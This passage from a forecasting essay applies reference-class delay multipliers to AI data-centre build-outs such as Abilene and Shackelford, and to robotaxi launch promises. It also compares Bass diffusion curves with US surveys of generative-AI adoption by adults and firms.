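Fayetteville, Georgia, probably doesn't belong in the calculation, because its shortfall looks more like a revised estimate than a broken promise. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* shows all four buildings running by June 2026, with 636 megawatts of IT power, at most 890 megawatts in total, and no further growth projected. Epoch had already called the site borderline, and it says its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

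The delay at Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio, is real. According to the dates in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the site will pass one gigawatt in July 2027, 14 months later than forecast. Its multiplier would still be only 1.27, because Epoch counts from 2022, when land was cleared for the first two buildings, long before Meta started on the newest part of the site.

The five finished cases have a geometric mean of 1.17, and adding Prometheus at 1.27 raises it only to 1.18. Some of the inputs are uncertain. For the first phase at Abilene, SynMax reports two conflicting completion dates, 31 July and 30 September 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* doesn't count the second building as fully operational until 24 December. The multiplier is 1.08, 1.23 or 1.45, depending on which date the forecaster accepts. The table uses Crusoe's date because Crusoe made the promise.

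A bigger problem is that most of these deadlines were published late in construction, when much of the uncertainty had gone. Crusoe published its June 2025 deadline on 21 May 2025. Counted from that day, the planned wait was 1.3 months and the actual wait was 4.3, a multiplier of 3.3. Counting from the start of construction adds the months already worked to both the planned and the actual duration, which brings the multiplier closer to 1.

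The best single comparison for Shackelford is therefore Abilene's second phase, whose deadline Crusoe announced 13 months ahead. The remaining time there turned out to be 1.30 times as long as planned. Shackelford had 28 months left when Epoch updated its page in July 2026, so the same factor gives full capacity around July 2029.

### Blending, testing and the range

Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives a broader construction figure, based on the schedules of 112 buildings, including stations, offices and museums. The mean overrun was 32% and the median was 5%. The gap matters because a multiplier of 1.32 is above the data-centre class and 1.05 is below it. The blend should use a geometric mean, which probably lies between the two. The midpoint between them on a log scale is 1.18.

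This is almost the same as the class fit, so the weights make little difference and the blended multiplier is about 1.17. With a bit over half the weight on the class, using the median instead would give 1.11 and using the mean would give 1.23. The blended multiplier extends the 39.3 months to 46, which puts full capacity in June 2029, close to the date from Abilene's second phase. The average delay of 34% that Ansar reported for data centres in general would give December 2029.

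The leave-one-out test has to leave out whole sites, so neither phase at Abilene can help to forecast the other.

| Case left out | Class fit from other sites | Error of the class fit | Error of the buildings value, 1.18 | Error of the original deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 1–2 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Abilene, buildings 3–8 | 1.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
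| New Carlisle | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Wisconsin | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

On average, both corrections give more accurate forecasts than the original deadlines, but the class fit does no better than the buildings value, which comes from museums and railway stations. The buildings value has an average error of 0.15 when set to the mean and 0.13 when set to the median, about the same as the class fit. Five cases are too few to show which source is better, but they give a forecaster no reason to pay for a larger database of AI data centres unless it also contains early deadlines.

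The range formula for five cases gives an 80% range of 0.98 to 1.39 for the multiplier, or October 2028 to February 2030. The upper end is almost certainly too low. The multipliers are close together partly because the deadlines came so late, and two of the five cases share a site and a developer. One in five of the 112 buildings overran by more than 68%, and interpolating between that and the median gives about a 30% chance of exceeding 1.39, compared with 10% from the range formula. About 20% seems reasonable, so the forecast is mid-2029, with a 10% chance of finishing before October 2028 and a 20% chance of finishing after February 2030.

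Shackelford is also larger than anything in the reference class. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest known site, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power.

These dates assume that the campus eventually gets its 1,400 megawatts. Plans can change during construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, which Microsoft took over. Microsoft also replaced the design of its later Wisconsin buildings after grading the land for the old one. None of the six sites in the table was abandoned. Laplace's rule would therefore give the next site a 1 in 8 chance of being abandoned, but that estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption, and Epoch only tracks projects with a good chance of completion.

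On-time delivery is much worse in wider samples. SynMax examined 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that an industry database listed in September 2025 as due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts arrived on time. About 10 gigawatts came online in that period, but roughly half came from projects added to the database later, so the database's total was nearly right even though its dates for individual projects were poor. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. Projects with no sign of construction are the wrong comparison for Shackelford, where steel is already up.

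### Capacity as earned schedule

Once buildings start to open, the forecaster can update the date with the smoothing formula, using megawatts online in place of earned value.

Abilene has enough history to try the method. Its combined plan was 206 megawatts of IT power at month 13, 412 at month 22 (from the building permits Cleanview found) and 824 at month 25. The actual capacity comes from Epoch's dates. The table shows forecasts of the total duration for three values of the smoothing parameter b. Each forecast starts from the planned pace and adjusts it using the observed pace, which is each gain in earned schedule divided by the months it took.

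| Months elapsed | Megawatts online | Earned schedule | Forecast, b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8 | 206 | 13.0 | 30.8 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| 23.8 | 412 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| 27.3 | 618 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

Epoch estimates that the last two buildings opened at month 29. The average miss was 1.4 months with b = 0, 1.8 with b = 0.2 and 4.2 with b = 1. Forecasts that assumed the planned pace (b = 0) were the most accurate here, as they had been on many of the ordinary projects in the earlier tests. One site with three readings is very weak evidence, and the second reading is doubtful because Cleanview found buildings 3 and 4 still offline in June 2026, after Epoch's estimated date.

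Large values of b do badly because capacity is added a whole building at a time. On 28 July 2026, buildings 5 to 8 at Abilene all had roofs, but none counted towards capacity. If a forecaster counted each roofed building as half complete, Abilene would have stood at six buildings out of eight on that date, or 75%, instead of 50%. The weight of one half is invented, though. A forecaster would have to derive it from finished sites, and the plan would need dates for roofs as well as for completion.

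At Shackelford, construction milestones are the only option so far, because Epoch expects no capacity before August 2027. In April 2026, steel framing was under way on three buildings, and roofing had begun on one. Vantage had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but the state filing lists February 2027. SynMax considers 2027 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware. The building therefore has two published baselines, and a handover in January 2027 would be late against Vantage's date but early against the filing's.

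### Robotaxi launches

Robotaxi companies announce their launches publicly, so baselines are easier to find. It is harder to decide which launches to group together. The table compares the launch dates companies promised with the dates their services opened to paying or public riders. Where a company promised a period, the table again uses the end of that period.

| Company and city | Promise | Outcome | Multiplier |
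|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, no city named | In August 2016, for 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | None |
| Cruise, San Francisco | In November 2017, for 2019 | June 2022 | 2.2 |
| Waymo, Phoenix | In March 2018, for 2018 | October 2020, without a driver | 3.3 |
| Tesla, Austin | In April 2019, for 2020 | June 2025, with an employee on board | 3.6 |
| Waymo, Austin | In September 2024, for early 2025 | March 2025 | 0.9 |
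| Waymo, Atlanta | In September 2024, for early 2025 | June 2025 | 1.4 |
| Waymo, Miami | In December 2024, for 2026 | January 2026 | 0.5 |

The median of the six launches is 1.8. Ford has no multiplier, but its programme still counts as slower than all the others, and including it raises the median to 2.2. Cruise launched but stopped in October 2023 after an accident with a pedestrian, and General Motors later ended the programme. If the milestone is a service that lasts two years, Cruise also counts as a failure, and the median becomes 3.3.

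Using only launches since 2024 gives a ratio of actual to promised time of 0.9. On these figures, a company that promises to launch in a new city in 12 months would take between 11 and 40 months.

The two groups differ mainly in how mature the technology was, not in how recent they are. The early promises depended on technology that nobody had finished. All three recent launches are Waymo's, and Waymo already ran driverless cars elsewhere by then, so the remaining work was mostly mapping, depots and permits. This makes 0.9 a fair starting point for Waymo's next American city, though three cases with one operator are hardly independent. For a company that has never run a car without a human in it, the early group is the better reference class, despite its age.

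The definition of a launch matters at least as much. Waymo opened its Phoenix service on time, in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars. If that counts as a launch, Waymo's multiplier is 0.9 instead of 3.3.

The end-of-period rule also gives vague promises more favorable scores. Miami scores 0.5 because the rule sets the deadline for "2026" in December. If Waymo had promised mid-2026, the same opening would have scored 0.7.

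### Adoption by people and firms

Adoption has no planned date to multiply, so the forecaster instead takes the Bass model's p and q from earlier products. In their electronics test, Goodwin and colleagues used a regression to estimate q at about 0.36 for products from before the mid-1990s and 0.65 for later ones. The forecaster can compare the resulting curves with American surveys by setting p at 0.02, assuming that everyone in the market eventually adopts, and starting the curves at ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

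| Group and date | Older products | Newer products | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, August 2024 | 5% | 6% | 45% |
| Adults, August 2025 | 9% | 13% | 55% |
| Firms, September 2023 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Firms, August 2025 | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Firms, December 2025 | 10% | 16% | 17%, reworded question |

The figures for adults come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey people aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI. Those for firms come from the US Census Bureau's business survey.

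The analogy fails for adults because a camcorder or DVD player had to be bought, whereas anyone with a phone could try a chatbot the same day for free. Assuming a smaller eventual market would only make the forecasts lower. Bick and colleagues' comparisons with digital technology are little better. Three years after their first mass-market versions, about 20% of people used personal computers and 30% used the internet, but both required equipment that most homes lacked then and already had by 2022.

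Raising p doesn't make the curve fit both surveys. With q at 0.65, a p of 0.13 matches the 55% measured in August 2025 but implies 32% a year earlier, when the survey found 45%. Imitation would have made adoption slower at first and faster later. No Bass curve that starts in November 2022 and passes through both survey results can level off above about 65%. That ceiling is sensitive to small changes in the data, and would be 73% if the 2025 figure had been 57%. The model also assumes a fixed market, but chatbots keep gaining uses that may attract people who had no reason to try them before.

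For firms, the better analogy depends on which survey question is used. When the Census Bureau asked about AI use in producing goods or services, the share measured in August 2025 was 10%. That falls between the two curves, perhaps because a firm has to choose a tool, pay for it and change how people work, which is closer to a purchase. On this question, the pre-1995 products look like the better analogy. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about use in any business function, and the measured share rose to about 17%, which makes the later products look like the better analogy. A forecaster predicting how many firms will use AI in 2028 has to specify which question the forecast answers before choosing p and q.
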